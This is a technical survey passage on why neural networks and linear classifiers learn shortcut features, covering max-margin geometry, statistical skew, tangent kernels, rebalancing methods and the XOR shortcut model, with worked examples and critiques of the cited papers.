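Depth alone does not determine how training treats outlying examples. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR10 photographs of cars and trucks. They turned 50 of these into outliers by shifting each away from the average image of the opposite class. When the run reached the edge of stability, they continued one copy of it at the same step size and another at half that size.

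At equal training time (steps multiplied by step size), staying at the edge sped up learning on the outliers and slowed it on typical images. Moving the outliers equally far but in random directions largely removed the effect. Outliers that share a direction can activate the same neurons and reinforce one another's updates, whereas scattered outliers cannot.

### Limits of the stability condition

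The bounds cover all stable networks at once, and many different networks can be stable on the same data. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, constructs two for inputs whose d coordinates are all 1 or −1, with the product of the first two coordinates as the label. One has a separate neuron for each training example. The other has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two coordinates. For 100 examples in 10 dimensions, with the four combinations equally common, the networks compare as follows:

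| | One neuron per example | Four shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a new input | 0 | the correct label |
| Sum of all curvatures | 12 | 12 |
| Largest curvature | 0.12 | at least 1 |
| Squared norm | 9,200 | 16 |

Both networks are stable at a step size of 0.4, and the one that memorizes has the lower maximum curvature. This result is consistent with the theory of Liang and colleagues because the inputs all lie on a sphere. The only measure that favors the network that generalizes is its smaller norm.

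Harwani also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on addition modulo a prime. A method that seeks low curvature produced flatter networks, but they still only memorized the training examples. Networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, generalized. Combining the two methods led to generalization in as little as a quarter of the epochs that weight decay alone took.

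Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, has this effect because a neuron's contribution to the norm does not depend on how many examples activate it. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on high-dimensional data in which the error was about 1.105 after training with a large step size alone and 0.055 with weight decay.

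The theory also requires the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the curvature nearly vanishes once the outputs are large and correct. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) considers n evenly spaced points on a line with any labels ±1. It proves that some network labels every point correctly with outputs of ±γ and has a largest curvature of order at most (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For 100 points and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.0004. The stability condition therefore does not prevent memorization under the logistic loss, even on a line. The paper does prove a guarantee for the part of the line where the labels are uncertain and the network is not too confident.

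Language models have many layers and train with the multi-class logistic loss, so none of these bounds applies to them directly. Liang and colleagues caution that their depth measure is reliable mainly for data spread equally in all directions. It can overestimate how easily a network memorizes structured data, such as points on a few lines in a high-dimensional space.

Even where the bounds apply, they only cover new data from the training distribution, and the structure a network uses across examples may be a shortcut. If the cow on sand with the fence post is one photograph in 1,000, a neuron that responds to the post can correct the network's prediction for that photograph while barely changing the curvature, and the other neurons still rely on the background.

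## When the largest margin relies on a shortcut

On separable data, the geometry of the max-margin classifier partly explains why trained classifiers use a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts every label. But in the simplest dataset with a shortcut, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut.

### Four points and a counterexample

Nagarajan and colleagues start from a dataset with four distinct points. The intended feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the shortcut is +B for grass and −B for sand. Cows on grass and camels on sand form the majority group, in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority group.

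The only two signed inputs are (1, B) for the majority and (1, −B) for the minority. The point in their convex hull closest to the origin is (1, 0), so the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. This is true for any B, and even if only one photograph in a million belongs to the minority. However, convergence is slow, so a run that stops early can still rely on the shortcut.

The result changes if the intended feature is stronger in some photographs than in others. Suppose an invented dataset has two signed inputs, (1, 2) for a faint cow on grass and (4, −2) for a clear cow on sand. The nearest hull point to the origin is (1.6, 1.2). Used as the weight vector, this point gives both examples an output of 4, but it misclassifies a faint cow on sand, (1, −2), as a camel.

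| Signed training inputs | Max-margin direction | Output on (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (4, −2) | (1.6, 1.2) | −0.8 |
| The same, plus 1,000 copies of (4, −2) | (1.6, 1.2) | −0.8 |
| The same, plus (1, −2) once | (1, 0) | 1 |

Shape alone would also separate the first two inputs, but with a margin of 1 instead of 2. Using shape alone, the output for the clear cow on sand is above the margin, so the classifier can give the background some weight, which lowers this output but raises the output for the faint cow on grass.

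This can happen by chance even if shape is generally no clearer on sand than on grass. Suppose that 5% of all cow photographs are faint, whatever the background, and that the training set has 990 cows on grass and 10 on sand. About 50 of the cows on grass are then faint, but there is a 60% chance that none of the cows on sand are faint. If none are, the classifier is the one in the first row, because the clear cows on grass, (4, 2), lie too far from the boundary to affect it. With 100 cows on sand, the chance that none are faint falls to 0.6%.

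### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues describe this effect by comparing the lengths of two weight vectors. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector on the intended coordinates that gives every training example an output of at least 1, and let w_min be the shortest one that does so for the minority group. The gap between their lengths is the geometric skew. In the invented dataset, w_all has length 1 and w_min has length 0.25.

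Their theorem bounds the shortcut weight w_s of the max-margin classifier, scaled so that its smallest output is 1. With r = |w_min|/|w_all|, the proof gives

1 − 2√(r² + 1/(2B|w_all|)²) ≤ B·w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

The published statement has r in place of r², which makes the lower bound weaker than it needs to be.

The lower bound comes from a classifier that gives the intended coordinates the weights 2w_min and the shortcut the weight 1/B. On the minority, the intended part contributes at least 2 and the shortcut subtracts 1. On the majority, the shortcut contributes 1, and the intended part does not lower the output as long as w_min misclassifies none of these examples. Every output is then at least 1, so the squared norm of the max-margin weights is at most 4|w_min|² + 1/B². But if the shortcut adds at most B·w_s to any output, the intended weights must supply the rest on every example, which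 requires a norm of at least (1 − B·w_s)|w_all|. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. A further condition, that fitting the minority requires a sufficiently smaller norm than fitting the majority, ensures that w_s is not negative.

The upper bound follows because a positive shortcut weight lowers the minority's outputs by B·w_s. The intended weights must offset this, so their norm is at least (1 + B·w_s)|w_min|, and it cannot exceed |w_all|. This bound assumes the minority is no harder to fit than the majority.

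In the invented dataset, B·w_s is 0.6, and its bounds are 0.29 and 3. When the shortcut reverses, the output of an example that started at 1 falls by 2B·w_s, so the example changes class if B·w_s is above 0.5. The lower bound guarantees this change only when r is below 0.25, and r must be even smaller if the shortcut is weak.

The theorem covers tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately made easy. The intended feature predicts every label and has the same distribution in training and testing. Within each class, it is independent of the shortcut, which takes only two values and has its own coordinate. These conditions rule out simpler explanations for why a classifier relies on the shortcut. If the intended feature were noisy, for example, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut.

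Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether r is small in practice by fitting max-margin classifiers to random ReLU features of MNIST digits and of two CIFAR10 classes. In both cases the norm grew with the number of training examples, so a small minority can be fitted with a smaller norm than the full training set. The researchers do not explain the growth, but they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, like the faint cows above.

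### Tests on images and health data

In their main test, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using 50,000 random features. They added one shortcut coordinate with a value of ±100, about a tenth of the feature vector's norm. As they raised the agreement between the shortcut and the label from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily on data with the correlation reversed. They found a similar result with two classes of CIFAR10.

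An obesity dataset with 20 features, such as height, weight and habits, shows more clearly how small the weight on a shortcut can be. Trained on the original data, the max-margin classifier made no test errors and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. Nagarajan and colleagues then selected 581 training examples in which this feature agreed with the label and 10 in which it did not. After retraining on these examples, the feature's share of the length of the weight vector rose from 0.008 to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it did not. The smaller training set cannot explain the failure, since the classifier still did so well where the feature agreed.

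Neural networks have no equally simple margin, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far the parameters moved from their starting values before the network fitted the data. This distance grew with dataset size for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a ResNet, a deep image network, on CIFAR10, but the ResNet's distance leveled off when the learning rate decayed. They also drew colored lines on CIFAR10 images so that the color matched the class in half of them. The ResNet's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points once the match no longer held.

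Another of their experiments shows that a shortcut can be hard to notice. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% bluish and 0.1% greenish. A ResNet trained on them lost at least 20 points of accuracy on an all-greenish test set. The tint was independent of the label, so counting how often each color occurs with each label would not have revealed the problem. Each tinted image contains the same picture in its blue and green channels at different strengths. Subtracting green from blue gives a normal copy of the picture for bluish images and a negative for greenish ones. A classifier that relies on this difference works on the bluish majority but fails on the greenish minority.

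### Memorizing the exceptions

A positive shortcut weight need not cause errors, because the intended feature may still outweigh it. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the shortcut can outweigh the intended feature. In its setup, each input has a shortcut coordinate of ±B, an intended coordinate equal to the label, and d − 2 coordinates of standard normal noise. Without the noise, this would be the four-point dataset, and the max-margin classifier would ignore the shortcut.

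With noise, the classifier can use the shortcut for the majority and, as in very high dimension, fit each of the k minority examples through its own noise. A shortcut weight of 1/B adds 1 to each majority output and subtracts 1 from each minority output, so the noise must add 2 to each minority output to reach a margin of 1. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, with squared length d, the squared norm of the weights would be 1/B² + 4k/d. With 10 minority examples, 1,000 noise coordinates and B = 10, the squared norm is 0.05, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the intended coordinate.

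Real noise vectors are only roughly perpendicular. Puli and colleagues set the noise weights to a multiple γ of the sum of the minority's signed noise vectors. Each minority example gains about γd from its own vector, while every other example gains or loses a random amount of order γ√(kd). This random amount is small compared with γd if d is much larger than k.

Their theorem says that, for large enough n, the max-margin classifier has B·w_s greater than the intended weight with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if

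- the minority has fewer than n/10 examples,
- d ≥ C₁k log(3n),
- B > C₂√(d/k).

The model then classifies at most 50% of new minority examples correctly. The combined effect of the intended feature and the shortcut pushes its outputs on these examples toward the wrong class. The noise it memorized in training is unrelated to the noise in new examples, so it is equally likely to push an output toward either class.

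The constants in the proof are about 5.6 million for C₁ and 0.69 for C₂. With 1,000 training examples, the theorem therefore requires at least 45 million coordinates and a shortcut about 4,600 times as large as the intended feature. Puli and colleagues emphasize that d can be smaller than n, but with these constants that requires more than 100 million examples. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists but doesn't establish when it starts to matter in practice.

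In their much smaller experiment, they trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The model fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 similar examples with d = 100 also stayed below 40% test accuracy.

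Puli and colleagues attribute the linear result to the max-margin bias, but the run probably did not reach the ordinary L2 max-margin classifier. With 298 noise coordinates, a model cannot easily memorize about 100 examples without disturbing its outputs on the other 900. A standard approximation for Gaussian data suggests that the intended coordinate would contribute about 0.99 to the max-margin classifier's outputs and the shortcut only about 0.09, so this classifier would make almost no test errors.

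The optimizer may explain the difference. The training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹ within 50,000 epochs, far lower than gradient descent with a fixed step size could reach at its rate of 1/t. This suggests that the experiment used an adaptive method such as Adam, which Puli and colleagues used in their vision and language experiments. Adam tends toward the L∞ margin, which measures the norm of the weights by the largest one, so memorizing through hundreds of small noise weights adds little to the norm. The same approximation applied to the L∞ margin gives a classifier dominated by the shortcut, as in the experiment.

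### Losses that favor equal outputs

In this model, a classifier that uses only the intended coordinate gives every training example the same signed output. Puli and colleagues prove that no other linear classifier does this when there are more examples than coordinates. They therefore propose four losses that fall until an example's output reaches a target and rise beyond it. One adds a multiple of the squared output, a penalty known as spectral decoupling, to the logistic loss. In the linear experiment, this loss raised test accuracy from below 40% to 100%.

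An L2 penalty on the weights did not work as well. In a similar experiment with d = 800, the best accuracy was about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it. When the length of the weights is limited, a shortcut with a large coordinate can raise outputs using only a small weight.

Puli and colleagues also tested their losses on three common benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the model predicts whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, it predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the model does worst. In each cell, the first number comes from runs tuned with group labels in the validation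 data and the second from runs tuned without them.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

Just Train Twice uses a first model to predict which examples belong to the minority and gives them more weight when training a second. Spectral decoupling did at least as well on every dataset and needed only one round of training. But each figure averages only two runs, and the standard deviation for the logistic loss on CelebA was 9.4 points in the first setting. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved that baseline's result by more than 20 points. The baseline's best run stopped at epoch 13 with similar losses in both groups, so Puli and colleagues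 suggest that its learning rate and weight decay had also kept the outputs from growing apart.

Equal outputs are a good target only if the intended feature is about equally strong in every example. In the invented dataset, the max-margin classifier already gives the faint cow on grass and the clear cow on sand the same output, so a loss that favors equal outputs leaves the background weight unchanged.

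*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also objects that the max-margin bias cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning, because networks trained with the squared loss learn shortcuts too. Adding a very strong penalty (λ/2)·output² to the logistic loss gives approximately a squared loss. The penalty keeps outputs small, so the logistic loss is close to log 2 − y·output/2, and the total loss is approximately (λ/2)(output − y/(2λ))², up to a constant.

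*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) changes the inputs instead of the loss. It shows that the max-margin classifier favors directions in which the data vary most, and proposes removing this bias by whitening, which rescales the data to equal variance in every direction. If the data have mean zero, the squared length of the weight vector after whitening equals the average squared output on the training set. The max-margin classifier for whitened data therefore keeps every output at 1 or above while minimizing their average square, which also pushes them to be equal. Whitening would solve the linear task of Puli and colleagues when there are more examples than coordinates, but it would not change the classifier for the invented dataset.

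### Discarding majority examples

Copying minority examples does not change the max-margin classifier, but discarding majority examples can, because it removes points from the convex hull. In practice, people discard majority examples at random until all groups are the same size. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, attribute the success of this method to the tails of the data distribution.

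The largest of 100 standard normal values is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A large group therefore extends farther from its center than a small one and comes closer to the boundary. For values spread uniformly over an interval, both maxima lie close to its end, so group size hardly matters.

Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that each group has the same round distribution around its own center, with intended coordinate ±μ and shortcut coordinate ±ψ. Let D be the largest deviation from the center in the majority group minus the largest in the minority group. For weights of length 1, the signed outputs at the two groups' centers differ by at most 2ψ. If D exceeds 2ψ by a small amount, the example closest to the boundary always belongs to the majority, so the minority has no influence on the classifier, whose direction tends to (μ, ψ). Chaudhuri and colleagues prove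 this and show that discarding data lowers the worst-group error in this case. If D becomes negligible compared with ψ as the groups grow, the classifier ignores the shortcut even if no data is discarded.

However, this model rarely makes errors. With 10,000 examples in each majority group, 100 in each minority group, standard normal deviations, μ = 5 and ψ = 0.6, the shortcut raises the minority's error rate from about 0.3 per million to about 0.5 per million. The groups have to lie far apart for the training data to be separable, so new examples rarely cross the boundary.

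The gains on real data are much larger. Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image network on equal-sized groups, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95% to 91%. The results were similar when they kept only the four highest-variance directions, along which the data had long tails. These results are consistent with their theory, but discarding examples also makes the groups equally frequent, which can itself affect the result when training stops before the max-margin limit.

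In the invented dataset, whether discarding cows on grass works depends on chance. Suppose the 10 cows on sand are all clear and a developer keeps 10 random cows on grass. There is a 60% chance that these are all clear too, in which case the classifier ignores the background. Otherwise, at least one faint cow on grass remains and the classifier doesn't change. Adding one faint cow on sand would make the classifier ignore the background every time.

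Nagarajan and colleagues suggest keeping all the data but multiplying the minority's margins by a constant c below 1 before maximizing the smallest margin. Unlike weighting the loss, this changes the limit. In the invented dataset, c = 0.25 gives exactly (1, 0). With c = 0.1, the weights become (2.2, −0.6), and the classifier starts to misclassify very faint cows on grass. Both this method and discarding data require knowing which examples belong to the minority.

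According to *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), balancing the groups is not always enough either. Khani and Liang study minimum-norm regression with more coordinates than training examples. In one case, the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training input is z = (1, 0), which has s = 1 and target 2. Adding the shortcut changes the solution from 2z₁, with a squared norm of 4, to z₁ + s, with a squared norm of 2.

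On new inputs, z₁ + s equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 2, the shortcut makes every prediction correct. If α is −2, it gives z₂ the wrong sign, which is worse than ignoring z₂. Khani and Liang prove that the shortcut values and targets in the training and test data are generally not enough to determine whether removing the shortcut helps, even if the shortcut and the target are independent. The effect of removing it also depends on the other coordinates, including directions that the training inputs never cover.

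### The last layer of a network

These linear results matter for deep networks partly because the last layer of a network is a linear classifier. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained networks normally, then retrained only the last layer on separate data with equal-sized groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, so the network had learned features that identify the bird even though its original last layer relied on the background.

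They also tried group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. Its networks reached 90.6% without last-layer retraining and 90% with it. Across six image and text datasets, methods designed to resist shortcuts beat ordinary training by at most one or two points after the last layer was retrained. Most of their benefit therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features rather than from better features. But Izmailov and colleagues started from pretrained networks, which may already have contained many of the features the tasks required.

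*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that rebalancing often requires knowing in advance which correlation will break, which is unrealistic when a dataset contains many. The paper instead proposes generative classifiers, which model what the inputs of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart. According to the paper, ordinary classifiers fail because once the shortcut fits the majority examples confidently, those examples provide little gradient for learning the intended feature, and the model then memorizes the minority examples.

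A network that learns its features from scratch may never learn the intended one well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the intended rule is XOR, a quadratic function of the inputs, and the shortcut is simpler. The paper proves that the shortcut competes with the intended feature during training and eventually suppresses it when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Retraining the last layer could not fully repair such a network, because the features needed for the intended rule would be weak or missing.

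## Which feature is learned first, and why training time matters

Gradient descent converges to the max-margin classifier only as the number of training steps goes to infinity. Real training stops earlier, when the classifier still depends on things that don't affect the limit, such as how often the shortcut agrees with the label. The dataset with four distinct points shows this clearly because its max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut.

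### The first step

In that dataset, the signed inputs are (1, B) for the majority and (1, −B) for the minority, with the intended feature first. Let p be the majority's share of the examples. If the weights start at zero, every output is zero, so the loss has the same slope on every example. The first step therefore moves the weights along the average signed input:

p(1, B) + (1 − p)(1, −B) = (1, (2p − 1)B).

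With p = 0.9 and B = 2, the shortcut weight moves 1.6 times as far as the intended weight. A cow on sand, (1, −2), then gets an output proportional to 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, so the model classifies it as a camel, even though shape predicts every label and background predicts only 90% of them.

A larger background coordinate makes the shortcut weight grow faster, and the model also multiplies that weight by the coordinate when it computes an output. The model therefore starts out misclassifying the minority if (2p − 1)B² is greater than 1.

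### How long the lead lasts

Nagarajan and colleagues follow the whole run for gradient flow with the exponential loss. Let s be B times the shortcut weight, so that the shortcut adds s to every majority output and subtracts s from every minority output. The majority pushes the shortcut weight up in proportion to p·exp(−s), and the minority pushes it down in proportion to (1 − p)·exp(s). The two balance when

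s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)).

From zero, s rises toward this value and never falls again. Training doesn't unlearn the shortcut in this dataset. The intended weight just keeps growing, roughly like log t, until the shortcut makes little difference. For B = 2, this works out as follows:

| Majority share p | Limit of s | Time until the minority is correct | s relative to the intended weight at t = 1,000 | At t = 10⁶ | At t = 10¹² |
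|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 3.1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 2.30 | 43 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 3.45 | 470 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The time needed to classify the minority correctly is roughly inversely proportional to the minority's share. Even after that, the classifier can still fail when the background is unusually strong. With a 99.9% majority, for example, the classifier at time 10⁶ misclassifies a cow on sand if the background is more than about three times as strong as in training.

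Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of frequency statistical skew, as opposed to geometric skew, which changes the limit itself. Their theorem covers any of their easy tasks in which the intended coordinates have the same distribution in both groups of the training set, so that there is no geometric skew. For large t, the shortcut's contribution to an output, relative to the intended feature's, lies between constant multiples of

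ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M ln t) and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Here M is the largest output of the max-margin classifier on the training set, and c = 2(2M − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero when p is 0.5 and rise with p. The upper bound grows without limit as p approaches 1, but the lower bound levels off, so the theorem proves less about very small minorities than the exact solution for four points suggests.

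### Copying the majority

Copying examples changes their frequency but not their geometry, so it can test statistical skew separately from geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 MNIST digits and made two versions of each, one with an added shortcut channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. This control set has neither geometric nor statistical skew. They then copied majority examples until they outnumbered the minority by 10 to 1. A fully connected network trained on the larger set was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut's strength and in its correlation with the label.

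A ResNet gave a similar result on CIFAR10, with colored lines as the shortcut and the same 10-to-1 ratio. But the ResNet trained on the control set, which had neither skew, was not completely robust either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this has other causes, specific to how networks learn features.

They also tested a linear classifier on the obesity data. The two groups had equal numbers of distinct people, but copies raised the majority's share to 75% or 85%. The classifier trained for up to 10,000 epochs, far longer than it needed to fit the data. The weight on public transport approached its near-zero limit very slowly, and more slowly at 85% than at 75%.

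Copying minority examples until the groups are equally frequent removes statistical skew, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that importance weights matter early in training. Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest an L2 penalty, which speeds up convergence and does not require knowing which examples belong to the minority.

### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel extends the first-step calculation to networks. For two inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the gradients of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters:

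K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. For a linear model, it is x·x′. In most networks the kernel changes during training, but with suitable scaling it stays fixed in the limit of infinite width.

With a fixed kernel and the squared loss, the errors on the training set split into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Each part shrinks like exp(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the training time, so the model fits the parts with the largest eigenvalues first. An eigenfunction extends an eigenvector to new inputs.

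For a linear model on the four points, with p = 0.9 and B = 2, the eigenvalues are 4.69 and 0.31. The leading eigenfunction weights the background 2.3 times as much as the shape and misclassifies the minority. The model learns this eigenfunction 15 times as fast as the other one. But with the squared loss, the shortcut weight then decays exponentially and is below 0.001 by time 20, whereas with the exponential loss it would never decrease.

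*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves that, for linear networks trained on Gaussian clusters, directions toward a cluster have larger NTK eigenvalues if the cluster contains more of the data or its mean is farther from the origin. Networks learn directions with larger eigenvalues faster, so they learn the shortcut first if it defines the largest clusters.

The paper also finds that the shortcut can keep its influence after convergence. Suppose the cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, and let v be the average variance of each coordinate within the clusters. With the squared loss, the direction toward a cluster that holds a share π of the data ends up with a weight of size π/(π + v). For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, these sizes are nearly equal when the clusters are tight (0.998 and 0.98 at v = 0.001) but differ widely when the clusters are spread out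 (0.82 and 0.33 at v = 0.1).

To test this on a real network, the researchers measured how closely a labeling of the training images aligns with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels aligned more closely than the correct labels. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that the measure can find an unknown shortcut. They also report that it can miss one shortcut when a stronger one is present.

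### A condition for the early lead

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use the tangent kernel to derive an explicit condition. If α is the majority's share, β_s the strength of the shortcut and β_c the strength of the intended feature, the shortcut leads at the start when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Under this condition, for some period at the start of training, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. The theorem does not give the length of this period.

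The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel and starting outputs that average zero. It also assumes that separate sets of parameters process the two features and that each feature has the same strength in every example. A linear model on the four points satisfies the assumptions about the kernel, with strengths B² and 1, so the condition becomes (2p − 1)B² > 1, which matches the first-step calculation. It is much less clear how to measure the two strengths in a real network before training, and Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave them undefined.

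If their condition holds, an example's early loss depends mainly on whether it contradicts the shortcut, not on how hard its intended feature is to recognize, so early loss can help find the examples that contradict it. Just Train Twice relies on a similar pattern. Fazla and Hashemi instead train one model on the shortcut and a second to learn what the first misses, which gives each example two difficulty scores. By selecting 10% of the Waterbirds training set with these scores, they improved the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 11.33%.

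### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A related property, extractability, is how easily the feature can be extracted from a pretrained model's internal representation rather than from the raw input.

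In one experiment, the data had two features, an intended one and a shortcut, embedded in 100 dimensions. The intended feature always predicted 90% of the labels, while the scale of the shortcut varied. When the shortcut was 64 times as large but predicted only 85% of the labels, trained ReLU networks relied on it more than the statistically optimal classifier did, and this excess was greater in deeper networks.

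Linear models showed little of this bias because these classes overlap, unlike those in the four-point calculation, so the logistic loss has a finite minimum. Multiplying a coordinate by 64 divides its best weight by 64, which leaves the model's predictions at the minimum unchanged. Scale still affects how quickly the model reaches that minimum.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that wide two-layer linear networks have no availability bias and that comparable ReLU networks do, but their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The linear result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that each class is tightly concentrated, in which case the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction. Rescaling a feature then changes only the size of the learned function, which their measure of bias ignores. For ReLU networks, they approximate the kernel with a quadratic formula, and the bias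 appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure.

In one of these experiments, each image contained a circle and a square whose colors represented the two features. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object's color, even when it was less predictive than the smaller object's. In another, the researchers trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted 99% of the labels. Shrinking the visible background or removing its color made the network more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background. A developer could measure the size and color of backgrounds before training.

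### Early alignment in ReLU networks

A fixed tangent kernel leaves out feature learning, which matters most when a network starts from small weights. A neuron with small weights grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it stays small for a while, and its direction can change completely in that time. Many neurons therefore turn toward a few directions before any of them contributes much to the output. This is called early alignment.

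The update moves a neuron's weight vector along the average of y·x over the examples that activate it, or in the opposite direction if its output weight is negative. If cows and camels are equally common in the four-point dataset, each camel's input is the negative of a cow's, and a neuron is active on exactly one of the two. The average is therefore the same for every neuron, so neurons with positive output weights turn toward (1, 1.6) and the others toward (−1, −1.6). This update favors the shortcut as much as the linear model's first step does.

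*Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies how the number of examples n affects alignment. With perpendicular inputs, the number of possible directions grows like 2ⁿ. But once n exceeds roughly d log d, where d is the input dimension, the possible directions lie close to those for the full data distribution. Boursier and Flammarion expect these to be few when the labels follow a simple rule, though they prove it only in special cases. When there are few, even a very wide network behaves much like a narrow one.

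As a result, a network can stop short of fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion call the number of examples beyond which this happens the optimization threshold. They prove that it exists when the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the network trains on the squared loss from small enough weights. With n at least of order d³ log d, the network converges with high probability to

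ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x).

Here β₊ and β₋ are the ordinary least-squares fits to the examples on either side of the true rule's zero boundary. The result is nearly linear and fits little of the noise, however many neurons the network has.

The theorem also assumes that the input distribution is symmetric, has covariance close to the identity, and has no inputs near the boundary. Ignoring the constant, d³ log d is about 2,300 for 10 dimensions and 4.6 million for 100.

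Leaving noise unfitted improves predictions, but the same mechanism could be harmful if the unfitted examples are informative. A network with only a few distinct neuron directions might leave a rare minority group unfitted, as it does noise, although the theorem does not cover that case.

### A shortcut that suppresses the intended feature

In the four-point dataset, the shortcut only delays learning of the intended feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives conditions under which a shortcut suppresses it. Every input has d coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. No other coordinate correlates with the label on its own. The average of the input multiplied by its label is therefore 1 − 2λ in the third coordinate and zero in the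 others, so a linear first step would learn only the shortcut.

The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained with the logistic loss on fresh examples at every step. Up to constants, its main conditions are that

- λ is much smaller than 1/log d,
- the network has many more than (log d)⁵ neurons,
- the starting scale θ of the weights is small, but not smaller than a power of 1/d,
- each batch has many more than d(log d)⁶/θ² examples.

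With suitable step sizes, accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. This happens even with data that would be enough to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

At first, the weights for both features can grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut gets a head start that is larger by a factor of about √d. Once the network fits the majority examples confidently, they provide little gradient, and the intended feature's growth slows by a factor of exp(−γ), where γ is the average margin size. The minority examples are too few to make up for this.

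If λ stays constant as d grows, the shortcut stops growing when γ reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), twice the limit of s in the linear case. The paper analyzes what happens next only in a simplified model with one neuron, where the intended feature eventually overtakes the shortcut. If its weight starts at 0.001, this takes about 18 units of time for λ = 10%, 84 for 1% and 570 for 0.1%. In simulations of a ten-neuron network in 100 dimensions, some neurons also learned the intended feature when λ was large enough, while others kept the shortcut.

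### Whether longer training helps

These accounts are largely consistent about the start of training, when a shortcut gains from being frequent, large and simple, but they differ on the effect of training longer. In a linear model without geometric skew, longer training always reduces the shortcut's relative influence, although very slowly. In the XOR model with a very rare minority, the shortcut still dominates after as many steps as the network would need to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

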